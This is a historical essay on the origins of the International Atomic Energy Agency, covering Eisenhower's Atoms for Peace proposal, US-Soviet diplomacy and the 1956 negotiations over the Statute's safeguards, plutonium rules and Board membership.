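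Proportional gifts would weaken the Soviet Union more than the United States, though they seem fairer because the ratio stays the same and the American lead shrinks. Suppose either country needs about 80 bombs to cripple the other. If both give up half, the United States still has six times what it needs, while the Soviet Union no longer has enough. Oppenheimer had made a related point in an article that June, writing that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would be little comfort once the Russians had their two-thousandth. Past a certain number, an extra bomb adds little, so giving one up makes little difference, but in 1953 only the United States was anywhere near that position.

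This assumes large contributions, but Eisenhower had promised small ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union were still producing fissile material. If the Soviet Union needed material for another 200 bombs before it could risk a war, and made enough for 50 a year, it would reach that total in four years. If it gave the bank a tenth of its output, it would add enough for 45 a year and take about five months longer. The stockpiles would shrink only if contributions exceeded production, and neither government intended to give that much.

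The plan therefore could not achieve everything Eisenhower wanted. Contributions large enough to slow the arms race would have favoured the United States, while any that Moscow could safely accept would have barely slowed it. Soviet officials could work this out, and they would also have seen that bargaining for a smaller share would reveal to Washington roughly how little material they had.

In their written reply of April 1954, the Soviets objected that contributing such small amounts would not reduce the material going into weapons and that power reactors would produce more of it. They were right on both points. The American answer, that the plan had never been meant to control weapons, is hard to reconcile with the second of Eisenhower's four objectives. The bank never became the large store of material that Eisenhower had described.

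### What Eisenhower wanted

Writers have explained the speech as an attempt at arms control, as propaganda, as a way to open export markets for American reactors, and as a way to reassure a frightened public. The documents support some of these explanations much better than others.

Plenty of evidence supports the view that the proposal was propaganda. A 1956 history by State Department officials lists the purposes the proposal had served, beginning with its appeal to world opinion, which had helped counter a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. Jackson's letter of 29 December reads like a plan for a publicity campaign. He wanted broadcasts, friendly foreign diplomats to speak up for the American side, and a nuclear power plant in West Berlin, where he expected the effect to be "absolutely electrifying". He also wrote that the White House had anticipated the Soviet reply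 "weeks if not months ago", and that Moscow could hardly have answered differently without admitting it was "hopelessly trapped".

Jackson was a publicist trying to cheer up colleagues who thought the Soviet reply was clever, so he may have exaggerated how much he had foreseen. But Cutler had reasoned in much the same way in September about the earlier ideas for easing tension. He thought such offers were valuable less because Moscow might accept them than because of what the United States would be free to do after a refusal. In January 1955, once the programme existed, the Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) recommended coordinating public announcements about nuclear weapons with news of peaceful uses, with overseas opinion in mind. This is good evidence of how officials handled the subject a year later, but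 not of what Eisenhower intended in 1953.

Arms control is the hardest motive to judge, because the administration had not decided what it wanted. When officials met on 28 December to discuss how to follow up the speech, Bowie quarrelled with Frank Nash of the Defense Department. Bowie believed the president had offered to negotiate on atomic weapons alone. Nash thought this would be suicidal, since without atomic weapons the United States would be outnumbered in troops and conventional arms, and the Pentagon was planning to rely on atomic weapons more than ever. Jackson sided with Nash for the time being, saying that Eisenhower had never meant to pursue atomic disarmament separately or to let any talks interfere with the planned build-up of the American arsenal.

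If Jackson was right, the speech was hardly a disarmament proposal. Eisenhower agreed only in part, replying on 31 December in a memorandum summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America’s Atomic Strategy*. He approved Jackson's list of actions, provided that Dulles and Strauss agreed, but had reservations about the argument on disarmament. He thought total disarmament was unrealistic because it would need very strict inspection, which he believed the Soviet Union would never accept. He was less sure about atomic weapons. He thought the American lead should not settle the matter by itself, because these weapons might favour whichever country was willing to strike first. He asked for a meeting with Dulles, Wilson, Strauss and Jackson to think the problem through.

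Eisenhower raised that question in a private memorandum three weeks after a successful speech, which suggests that he was interested in more than propaganda. He seems to have been serious about reducing the danger, but he had no plan for doing it and did not intend to slow the build-up while he looked for one. The bank gave him something to offer in the meantime. If the Soviet Union joined, the two governments would begin to cooperate in a small way, and if it refused, the United States would still look like the side that wanted peace.

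The case that export markets motivated the speech is much weaker, at least for 1953. American industry wanted a larger role in atomic energy. Before Eisenhower took office, the head of the chemical company Monsanto had suggested to him that private firms should build reactors, and Eisenhower was sympathetic. But that discussion was about producing power and plutonium at home, under a law that still required the government to own all fissile material. The State Department's list of purposes does not mention exports, although the paper was confidential and its drafters had no need to hide a commercial motive. Jackson's proposed reactor in Berlin was a political showpiece that governments would have helped to pay for. The hope of selling reactors may have won the programme supporters later, but the papers that led to the speech show little sign of it.

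The wish to reassure the public explains how the speech changed better than it explains why the project started. Oppenheimer's panel had wanted to alarm people because it thought they did not understand the danger. Wilson and others feared that candour would alarm them too much. The proposal for an agency let Eisenhower describe the danger and offer some hope in one half-hour speech, which satisfied both camps. He also offered hope abroad by promising power and medicine to countries with no atomic programmes of their own. They had reason to hold him to that promise whether or not the Soviet Union ever contributed any uranium.

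## The negotiations of 1954 to 1956: from two governments to more than eighty

The United States took almost three years to turn Eisenhower's speech into a treaty, beginning with private notes to Moscow and ending with a conference of 82 states.

| Stage | Who took part | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| January 1954 to October 1955 | The United States and the Soviet Union | An exchange of diplomatic notes |
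| Summer 1954 to August 1955 | The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal | The eight-state draft of 22 August 1955 |
| February to April 1956 | The same eight, plus the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India | The twelve-state draft of 18 April 1956 |
| September to October 1956 | 82 states | The Statute, approved on 23 October 1956 |

### The notes of 1954

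Secretary of State Dulles opened the talks on 11 January 1954 by handing the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, a note on procedure. He suggested that the two governments talk alone at first and bring in others when the subject required it. He was willing to hear Soviet proposals on nuclear weapons but wanted to start modestly, with the agency. Eight days later Zarubin replied that the Soviet Union would take part if the meetings alternated between the agency and its own proposal for an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons.

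Molotov gave Dulles a draft of this promise on 30 January, at a conference in Berlin. In the text that Dulles telegraphed to Washington, the signatories would accept an "unconditional obligation" not to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass destruction. Molotov wanted five governments to sign it and to join the later talks: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and communist China. Dulles refused to negotiate with China, which the United States did not recognise. In March the Soviet government agreed to postpone the choice of other participants until the talks expanded, so the two governments could discuss the agency first.

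America's allies saw the plan for the agency before Moscow did. Meyers's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1954) records that on 27 February State Department officials agreed to show an outline to British and Canadian diplomats that day and to the French the following Monday. Dulles gave it to Zarubin on 19 March. Under the plan, the agency would run the bank that Eisenhower had described, share information and provide technical help. It would also have laboratories to check deliveries and, perhaps later, plants to make and process fuel.

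Molotov replied in Geneva on 27 April, mostly ignoring the outline. He now insisted that governments accept the pledge before any talks on peaceful uses. His objection that power reactors would add to the material for weapons was strong. A reactor running on natural uranium makes up to about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Each of the reactors that Britain was building at Calder Hall, in north-west England, would produce about 180 megawatts of heat. In 300 days it could make about 50 kilograms of plutonium, compared with the roughly six kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb.

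Dulles doubted this at first. Gerard Smith, his adviser on atomic energy, later wrote that he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov had been "better informed technically than he". The Americans had promised safeguards in answer to a Soviet objection before they had a method. Smith wrote that when the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread of this material, the best the Americans could reply was that "ways could be found". David Fischer quotes both remarks in his official history of the IAEA.

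Dulles answered informally on 1 May and at length in a memorandum of 9 July. According to the State Department's 1956 history, the Americans rejected the pledge as "a mere paper promise". They thought it might even make war more likely, because an aggressor could hope that its victim would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence. They also told Moscow that they felt free to create the agency with other countries, although the Soviet Union would always be welcome. Fischer dates this warning to the May note, but the Soviet government had it by July at the latest.

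The Soviet government did not answer until 22 September. Gromyko, by then at the foreign ministry in Moscow, repeated the demand for a pledge but offered to examine American ideas for keeping peaceful material out of weapons. He also explained for the first time what kind of agency his government wanted. He said that no group of states should be able to impose its will on the others, that the agency should not harm any member's security, and that questions of security should go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The next day Dulles told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not suspend its efforts while waiting for Moscow. The two governments agreed to publish their correspondence, which by then ran to 13 documents, according to Bechhoefer's *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959).

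The Soviet government made the main concession on 29 November, when it agreed that talks on peaceful uses could go ahead without the pledge, though it still wanted the pledge and blamed the United States for blocking it. It also accepted an American suggestion that experts from both countries study the problem of diversion. The two sides could now put aside their old argument over whether a ban or a system of control should come first, because the Soviet Union no longer required a ban before talks and the United States had stopped presenting the agency as a disarmament plan.

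### What Washington did in the meantime

While the notes went back and forth, the United States began to provide some of the help Eisenhower had promised. Congress first had to rewrite the McMahon Act as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August. The new law let the government share civilian nuclear technology and material with another country under an "agreement for cooperation". The other country had to guarantee that it would not use them for weapons or pass them on without permission, and the agreement had to be submitted to the congressional committee on atomic energy 30 days before it could take effect. The Act also allowed the president to join an international pool of nuclear material and let private companies in the United States own reactors under licence.

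The United States already had agreements with Britain, its wartime partner, and with Belgium and Canada, which had supplied uranium for its bombs. In May 1955 it concluded its first agreement under the new law, with Turkey. In June Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. Fischer counts US agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The Soviet Union made competing offers and had agreements with 26 countries by 1968. Senator John Pastore, a supporter of nuclear energy, warned that if the Soviets were first to bring its benefits to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

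Most of the American agreements provided for the IAEA to take over the safeguards one day. The Soviet Union asked its customers only to promise peaceful use and to return the used fuel. Both countries were spreading equipment and skills that a weapons programme could also use. They also made governments less dependent on the agency by letting them get reactors without it.

Training was a smaller part of the programme. In his September speech, Dulles had promised a reactor school for foreign students and places for foreign doctors at American cancer hospitals. By 1955, according to Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge*, 31 students from 19 nations were attending the school in Chicago. Another 32 had signed up for a course at Oak Ridge on radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements used in medicine and research.

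The largest effort was an international scientific conference. Isidor Rabi, an American physicist, wrote the prospectus in the summer of 1954, and by mid-August he and officials were discussing details such as the location, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Scientific Conference* (1954). The General Assembly approved the conference that December, in the same unanimous resolution that endorsed the agency. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil and India sat on the advisory committee that prepared it. Soviet officials were planning the conference with Americans months before the Soviet government agreed to negotiate a statute for the agency.

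The conference met in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. The IAEA counts 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. Soviet scientists could attend a scientific meeting abroad for the first time since the war. Governments competed to release secrets, and France even published a method for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Only enrichment and bomb design stayed secret. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades and so solve the world's energy problems for good.

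Bhabha was far too optimistic, but his optimism was common, and it helped the agency. Many governments started research programmes after Geneva and took a keener interest in an organisation that might supply them. The conference also made it harder to control the spread of knowledge, since the agency could not ration what governments had already published.

### Eight states write a draft

By the summer of 1954 American officials had concluded that they might have to create the agency without the Soviet Union. They turned first to Britain and Canada, with which they had worked most closely on atomic energy. The three agreed to add France, along with Belgium and South Africa as the chief producers of uranium (Belgium's came from its colony in the Congo). Australia and Portugal followed, so that the group included every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced substantial amounts of uranium.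 Uranium still seemed scarce, and the Americans wanted the countries that would supply it to help design the agency.

State Department officials also considered adding Brazil and India to the group. It had no member from Latin America, and Australia and South Africa were the nearest it came to representing Asia and Africa. The officials expected a broader group's decisions to win more support. But they wanted a text quickly and thought even eight governments were rather many for drafting, so they left the group as it was.

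The Soviet refusal also changed what the agency was for. Eisenhower's bank made sense as a way to reduce stockpiles only if both sides contributed, and without Soviet deposits the Americans saw no point in handing over their own material. In November 1954 their UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a "clearing-house for requests". It would match countries that wanted material with countries that had it, without holding any itself.

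Britain proposed a first full draft along these lines in December. American, British and Canadian officials reworked it so that the agency could act as a clearing house, a bank or both, and showed it to the other five in March 1955. Morehead Patterson, the businessman whom Eisenhower had put in charge of the negotiations, wanted the agency to start soon, so he left many difficult questions, including the site of its headquarters, for it to settle later. The draft provided in broad terms for some inspection. The eight argued most about who would sit on the Board of Governors.

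They planned to collect comments, finish the text themselves, and then ask other countries to join. The text would need only eight ratifications. On 22 August 1955, two days after the Geneva conference closed, the State Department sent the draft to the 84 states that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization.

### The Soviet Union enters the talks

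In April 1955 the United States told Moscow that it was writing a statute with seven other countries. On 18 July the Soviet government replied that it was now ready to join the negotiations and would give the agency 50 kilograms of fissile material once the agency existed. Fischer describes the offer as 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in a form too dilute for weapons. The Hiroshima bomb contained about as much uranium-235, but the offer was small compared with the 40,200 kilograms of fissile material that Eisenhower set aside between 1954 and 1956 for reactors at home and abroad.

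The Soviet government wanted a small agency that would mainly give advice and pass on information. Suppliers would send material directly to the countries that asked for it, and those countries would be responsible for keeping it safe.

From 22 to 27 August, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia met in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion. Fischer calls this the first serious discussion of nuclear controls since the early days of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Neither side had a plan. Specialists at the time talked of "spiking" nuclear material with a strong gamma-ray source to make it easier to track, and some estimated that a single plant would need an enormous number of inspectors. Rabi, who led the American team, reported that the Soviet experts did not deny that inspection could work but showed no enthusiasm for it.

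American officials also had doubts, because promoting nuclear power would spread the means of making weapons and nobody knew whether safeguards could prevent that. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace. He decided against it because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower, and because other suppliers who worried less about diversion would take over the business.

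On 1 October the Soviet government accepted the eight-state draft as a basis for negotiation. It also asked for the agency to have its own inspectors and control over the material it supplied, which it had not wanted in July. The State Department saw "a radical change in Soviet thinking" and suspected that the Geneva talks had contributed to it. But in early 1956 the Soviet delegation proposed limiting the agency to token quantities of fissile material and capping its budget.

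### From twelve states to eighty-two

Countries outside the group had objected to its methods from the start. In the 1954 General Assembly, Burma and India complained that the Americans had left most of the world out of the drafting. A year later, Syria, Indonesia, Israel and Liberia also called for countries outside the group to have a larger role. Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution, which had divided the world into countries that made goods and countries that supplied raw materials.

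The eight gave way in October 1955. The press report *West's Proposals On Agency* describes the Western powers' proposal for an international conference on the final text, which was meant to satisfy critics such as India and the Scandinavian countries. The Soviet Union had made a similar suggestion the day before. To keep Moscow from taking the lead, the United States quickly invited four more governments to a drafting meeting in Washington: the Soviet Union; Czechoslovakia, a uranium producer that Moscow had asked to include; and Brazil and India, which had sat on the committee for the Geneva conference and came from regions that the eight had neglected.

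The twelve planned to meet in January 1956, but India asked for more time to prepare. Officials from the US State Department, Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission used the extra weeks to improve their proposals, which included much more detailed safeguards than the August draft. India then became the leading opponent of those safeguards.

The meeting ran from 27 February to 18 April. Wadsworth (1956), who had succeeded Patterson as the American negotiator, reported confidentially to Dulles that the delegates had also considered written comments from 36 other countries. The delegates adopted most articles unanimously. Votes on a few important ones were usually nine to three, with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India in the minority. The hardest question was again the Board, and the delegates adjourned for four weeks of private talks before settling on a formula that India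 had devised. Zarubin, who led the Soviet delegation, then suggested a single vote on the whole text. This let the twelve announce a unanimous agreement even though four of them had reservations about particular articles.

The wider membership also raised the number of ratifications needed to start the agency. The eight states had planned to begin after eight, while the twelve-state draft required at least eighteen, as Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Agency* (1956) reported.

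The conference at UN headquarters in New York opened in September. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) count 82 participating states, while the IAEA counts 81 that approved the text. Most had neither uranium nor nuclear expertise and were negotiating directly for the first time. Invitations went only to members of the UN and its specialised agencies, which left out communist China, North Korea, East Germany, Mongolia and North Vietnam.

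The newcomers proposed the vast majority of the amendments, and about half of those put to a vote passed. Some gave more power to the General Conference, where every member would have a vote. But the eight had largely settled the structure of the text a year earlier, and it still left most decisions to the Board. The newcomers probably gained more from their protests in 1954 and 1955, which had won Brazil and India a place in the drafting and the other countries a conference where they could propose changes.

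The delegates unanimously approved the Statute on 23 October, the day the Hungarian uprising began, and 70 states signed it on 26 October. Three days later Israel invaded Egypt, and Britain and France soon joined the attack. The Soviet Union crushed the uprising in early November. A unanimous vote might have been much harder to reach if the conference had met a month later.

### Why the Soviet Union joined

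Fischer thinks the agreement would have been inconceivable during Stalin's last years, and he counts it as part of the first major thaw between Moscow and Washington since the war. That is plausible, given Stalin's opposition to foreign inspectors. Stalin died in March 1953, but more than a year later Molotov was still refusing to discuss the agency without a pledge. The thaw explains the Soviet offer of July 1955 better than it explains Moscow's decision in November 1954 to drop that condition. In May 1955 the Soviet Union signed a treaty to end the occupation of Austria, and in July its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised fissile material to the agency at a summit with Eisenhower.

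Fear of exclusion fits the dates best, because the Soviet government repeatedly softened its position when other countries were about to go ahead without it. Gromyko's more flexible note of September 1954 came a day before Dulles spoke at the UN. The November concession came days before the General Assembly endorsed the agency, with the Soviet Union voting in favour. The Soviet government offered to join the negotiations after learning that eight countries were already drafting a statute, and it accepted their draft shortly before the Assembly debated it. This evidence is circumstantial and comes largely from American files.

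The historian David Holloway also gives weight to rivalry. In *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, he argues that Moscow did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy worldwide, and that it expected the agency to bring political influence and scientific collaboration. Soviet physicists had reason to want that collaboration. In July 1954 a commission under Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, reported that the country had fallen behind in some areas of nuclear physics, partly because its scientists had no contact with foreigners.

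Moscow's wish for influence in the developing world is clearest in what its diplomats did after joining. They asked for India, Indonesia and Egypt to sit on the first Board, wanted membership open to every state, and supported India's attempts to weaken safeguards. These positions make it harder to believe that Moscow joined mainly to stop other countries from getting the bomb, although some American officials thought the two powers shared that interest. A government with that aim would probably have insisted on safeguards for its own exports.

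Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, sees the main conflict as one between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* summarises her view that American-Soviet understanding was "at times strikingly good". Wadsworth's report supports this, since he found Zarubin cooperative and eager for a unanimous result. The divide between haves and have-nots matches the complaints in the General Assembly but fits the Washington votes less well, because the Soviet Union, which had plenty of fissile material, usually voted with India there.

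Joining would require little of the Soviet Union. Wadsworth pointed out that members did not have to provide material, contribute to a pool, put their bilateral agreements under the agency or accept any inspection. Their only firm obligation was to pay a share of a small administrative budget. He thought the Soviets had accepted that the agency would exist, knew that opposing it would look bad to the many countries that had hopes for it, and intended to steer it from the inside. Together with the dates, his account is the most convincing explanation of why the Soviets joined.

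The United States was just as careful about what it promised. At the Washington meeting, the Indian delegate openly challenged the Americans to commit to an amount of fissile material for the agency, and they declined.

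## The Statute of 1956: what states agreed, what they refused and how it was ratified

The Statute has 23 articles and an annex. Most of them describe what the agency may do once a member asks for help or offers it, and very few require anything of a member just for joining. That made the text easier to approve for governments that agreed on little else. The hardest arguments were about plutonium and seats on the Board.

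Sources differ on how many states approved the Statute. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the negotiations for the American government, write that 82 states attended the conference and all of them supported the text. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* gives 81, as do Hibbs and *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, by the French atomic official Goldschmidt (1977). Perhaps 82 delegations took part and 81 voted on the last day, but none of these accounts confirms this.

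### What joining required

Article II directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. The second duty covers only assistance that the agency provides, requests or supervises. A member that built a bomb with its own uranium and engineers would not breach the Statute.

Members must pay a share of the administrative budget, on a scale modelled on the UN's. Under Article VIII, they "should" also give the agency whatever information they think would help it, and they "shall" report what they learn from projects it has assisted. Bechhoefer and Stein conclude that joining alone obliges a state only to pay and to share information as it sees fit. Its other obligations begin when it signs an agreement with the agency for a particular project under Article XI.

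Article IX leaves suppliers just as free, allowing members to offer as much fissile material as they think advisable. The agency was supposed to accept all of it because, as the South African delegate explained, a right to refuse would defeat the purpose of drawing material out of weapons stockpiles. The Board could limit only deliveries of ordinary uranium and other materials, which might otherwise have swamped the agency. The text thus preserved Eisenhower's idea of a bank for fissile material, but members could keep their contributions at home until the agency told them where to send them. At Soviet insistence, the agency could demand for itself only what it "really" needed for its own facilities.

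Offers were to run for one calendar year at first. This suited suppliers who wanted to see how the agency performed, but it suited borrowers less well, since a reactor needs fuel for decades and the American bilateral agreements generally promised at least five years' supply. The United States tried to address this problem on the day the Statute opened for signature, when Strauss read out a message from Eisenhower offering 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promising to match whatever other members supplied until July 1960. Britain had offered 20 kilograms and the Soviet Union 50.

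The Americans had refused to make this commitment in the spring. Wadsworth (1956), in *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, had advised holding it back to keep some bargaining power while India was contesting the safeguards. He had recommended announcing a substantial first amount at the conference.

Most members were drawn to the agency by Article III, under which it must bear in mind the special needs of "under-developed areas". Article IV, however, bases the agency on the equality of all its members. Fischer points out that the Statute does not explicitly list technical assistance as a function of the agency, although it became one of the main ones. The closest listed function is the exchange and training of scientists, and the conference added the word "training" only at Poland's request. Hibbs found that members were still citing Articles III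 and IV in 2017 when they argued over who should get the money. By 1990 nearly all members, including developed countries, were receiving assistance, up from 20% in 1980, and the poorest members complained that most of it went to moderately developed countries.

### Safeguards for those who asked

Article III allows the agency to apply safeguards to its own projects, to an arrangement between states if they request it, and to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state requests it. Thailand proposed the last of these at the conference, on grounds of equality. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported the idea but gave no sign that they would put their own programmes under inspection. The clause placed no burden on any state in 1956, but after 1968 it gave the agency the authority to inspect entire national programmes, because the NPT obliged states to make the request.

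Article XII sets strict controls, but only for states that request the agency's involvement. The agency may examine the design of a reactor, require operating records and reports, and approve the method for reprocessing used fuel. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material. Bechhoefer and Stein call these powers unprecedented and are struck by how little controversy they caused. One reason may be that American inspectors already had much the same access under the bilateral agreements, and some governments preferred an international inspector to an American one. Another may be that voting for the text did not commit a state to accepting inspectors.

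The conference softened some details. The State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), the text the twelve states had approved in April, gave the agency a general power to approve the design of equipment. The final version limits that power to judging military use, health and safety, and whether inspectors could do their work. Switzerland won two changes by 77 votes to none. They allowed inspectors to question only people who handled the material in their jobs, and let a government send its own officials along as long as they did not get in the way. The Philippines wanted every team investigating diversion to include one Soviet inspector and two from the other leading nuclear states. Sweden objected that no country should have a right to places on an international staff, and the proposal never came to a vote.

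If inspectors found a breach, the Board would report it to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had first asked for the Council to control the whole agency, but settled for this duty to report. Fischer observes that this still let Moscow use its veto, which Baruch had tried to prevent in 1946. The United States accepted it with little resistance. In 1956 a breach meant a small country misusing a borrowed reactor, whereas Baruch had been thinking of a great power making bombs.

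The delegates also left two questions open that they might have settled.

The first was the meaning of "military purpose". France proposed limiting it to nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would have classed submarine reactors as peaceful. India proposed a definition covering the production, testing or use of nuclear and radiological weapons. Both countries withdrew their proposals, leaving the Board to judge each case. This vagueness has caused problems since. In 1979 the Board began to demand written assurances that assisted projects were peaceful, and Hibbs reports that a few states gave up future assistance on principle.

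The other issue was who would rule on disputes about the Statute. The eight-state draft had let any member take another to the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union opposed compulsory jurisdiction in any form, and the twelve adopted vaguer wording, which let states sign despite reading it differently. Wadsworth told Dulles that one side could still bring a case alone. Australia thought the text was ambiguous and wanted this right stated clearly. Bechhoefer and Stein, writing a year after Wadsworth, thought the clause apparently required both sides' consent. Venezuela signed on the condition that nobody could take it to court without its agreement.

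### India and the plutonium

The conference spent about half of its debating time on safeguards, and nearly all of that on objections India had first raised in Washington. Homi Bhabha, who ran the country's atomic programme, spoke for India in New York.

His government's basic complaint was inequality. India repeated it when it ratified, in observations printed with the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957). India argued that safeguards would apply only to countries that could not develop atomic energy without help, so the agency would divide its members into smaller states under inspection and great powers exempt from it. This, India wrote, would "increase rather than decrease international tension". India also thought that safeguarding the agency's uranium was discriminatory while some suppliers sold theirs without conditions.

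India also argued at the conference that safeguarded aid could free a country's own uranium for weapons. A country with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium that needs 40 for its power stations has 60 left for bombs. If the agency lends it 40 under safeguards, inspectors can confirm that the whole loan went into power stations, but the country can now use all 100 of its own kilograms for bombs. India therefore suggested that no state with a military programme should receive any help. The reasoning is sound, and inspecting the loan more carefully would not solve the problem. But the states that already had bombs were unlikely to ask the agency for help, so the rule would have done little to remove the inequality.

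The Soviet delegate, Zarubin, sided with India on the principle, although his government had called for inspectors a year earlier. He argued that a promise of peaceful use and regular reports were enough, and that inspection would make sense only if it came with a ban on nuclear weapons and covered suppliers too.

India had three specific objections to the April draft.

| | Draft of April 1956 | What India wanted | Final Statute |
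|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for safeguards | The agency's rights under Article XII, where relevant to the project | Only what each country's own agreement specifies | Unchanged; India submitted no amendment |
| Natural uranium and thorium | The country must account for them | No accounting | The country must account for them |
| Plutonium from the reactor | The agency decides what happens to it and holds whatever it does not allow the country to keep | The country stores it, under safeguards | The country keeps what it can use and deposits the rest, which it can reclaim |

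The second objection came from India, which wanted countries to account only for the fissile material they had received. A reactor can run on natural uranium and turn some of it into plutonium, so inspectors would have had no accounts for such a reactor's fuel or the plutonium it made. France, which produced its own uranium, joined India in asking to leave natural uranium out.

The quarrel centred on the third objection. The Americans pointed out that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time. They argued that if every country could store its own, stocks with no civilian purpose would build up around the world, and a government could turn its stock into weapons at short notice. India replied that under the draft the Board could decide for ever how much nuclear fuel each country had, and might refuse it for political or economic reasons. India also had a practical interest, because Bhabha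 planned to use plutonium in later reactors that would breed fuel from thorium, which India had in abundance.

Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia joined India in sponsoring an amendment, and the conference reached a compromise that became paragraph A.5 of Article XII. A country may keep plutonium, under continuing safeguards, "for research or in reactors, existing or under construction", and it specifies the reactors itself. It must deposit any excess with the agency to prevent stockpiling. If it later asks for the deposit back for the same kinds of use, the agency must return it promptly.

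Suppose a country's power reactor makes 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, its laboratories can use 2 kilograms, and a reactor it is building needs 20. Under the April draft, the agency could have let it keep all 50 kilograms or none. Under the Statute, the country keeps 22 and deposits 28 with the agency. If it then starts building another reactor that needs 28, it can reclaim the whole deposit.

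India thus gained a right to plutonium that the draft had left to the Board's permission, and the Board could no longer withhold it from a country it disliked. The United States kept the accounting for natural uranium and a rule against idle stockpiles. The American gain was larger at first, since Bechhoefer and Stein expected that, with the technology of the day, countries would have to deposit nearly all their plutonium. India's gain would grow as it built more reactors, which would increase its entitlement. The agreement removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

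It did nothing about the inequality, and India had the stronger argument on that point. The great powers had written rules for others that they would not accept themselves. Bechhoefer and Stein answered that three countries with atomic weapons were less dangerous than more than eighty. That is a good reason to have safeguards even if they are unfair, but it could hardly satisfy a government that was being told to remain without atomic weapons.

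### Seats on the Board

The Board has most of the agency's power, so its membership mattered more than any other question of organisation. The drafters rejected giving members votes in proportion to their contributions, because nobody could say how much uranium ore was worth a kilogram of enriched uranium or a year of an engineer's time. They also rejected permanent seats, because they could not predict which countries would lead in atomic technology.

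Article VI, as the conference approved it, produced a Board of 23:

- The five members most advanced in atomic technology, which everyone understood to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
- The most advanced member in each of the world's eight regions that the five did not represent. They covered North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, which left five seats.
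- Two of the uranium producers Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, taking turns.
- One supplier of technical assistance.
- Ten members elected by the General Conference, with at least one from every region except North America.

The outgoing Board would choose the first 13 members, and the Preparatory Commission would choose them for the first Board. The 13 that Wadsworth expected included at least ten of the twelve states that had drafted the Statute. He also counted 13 of the Board's 23 members as certain to work with the United States, one more than a majority required. The American delegation had secured that margin by adding two seats to India's original formula, the technical assistance seat and an elected seat that it expected to go to Latin America. India complained that the technical assistance seat would give Western Europe too much weight.

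The leading states did not have to contribute anything to the agency to keep their seats. The eight-state draft had reserved those seats for contributors, but the twelve states that revised it dropped the condition. At the conference, Denmark and Iran proposed an amendment to restore part of it, then withdrew the amendment after South Africa argued that contributions were too hard to measure.

African and Asian delegations wanted more seats for their regions. A proposal by Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria came closest to passing, with a tied vote of 26 to 26. All twelve drafting states defended the formula, and the American and Soviet delegates both asked the other delegations not to change it. Wadsworth called it a balance in which no part could change without upsetting the rest. Bhabha agreed to support it because other states would reopen the clauses they disliked if India did. The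 article passed by 71 votes to 1.

The critics won two concessions. The General Conference would consider a review of the whole Statute at its fifth annual session, and all six elected places on the Preparatory Commission went to countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America: Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. Later amendments went much further. The current text, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), no longer reserves seats for uranium producers, and the outgoing Board chooses 13 of 35 members, or 37%, compared with 57% in 1956.

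### What the newcomers won

The states that had no part in drafting the Statute had more success when they tried to strengthen the General Conference. Indonesia and Pakistan proposed the main changes. The votes on the Conference and the Board were as follows:

| Proposal | Sponsors | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference may discuss any matter under the Statute and make recommendations | Indonesia and Pakistan | 76 | 0 | 4 |
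| The Conference may decide questions that the Board refers to it | Indonesia and Pakistan | 63 | 1 | 14 |
| The Conference must approve the choice of Director General | Indonesia and Pakistan | 77 | 1 | 1 |
| The Conference sets the agency's general policy | Poland | 24 | 37 | 18 |
| Africa and the Middle East receive more Board seats | Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| Africa and the Middle East receive more Board seats | Liberia | 15 | 31 | 20 |

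The first change copied the UN Charter's article on the General Assembly. The April draft had allowed the Conference to make recommendations only to the Board, but now the Conference could make them to the members as well. Britain had the words "to the members" changed to "to the membership", so that the Conference could not single out one country and contradict an arrangement the Board had made with that country. Mexico protested that this would deprive the provision of practical value. Bechhoefer and Stein thought the meaning of the final wording was still doubtful.

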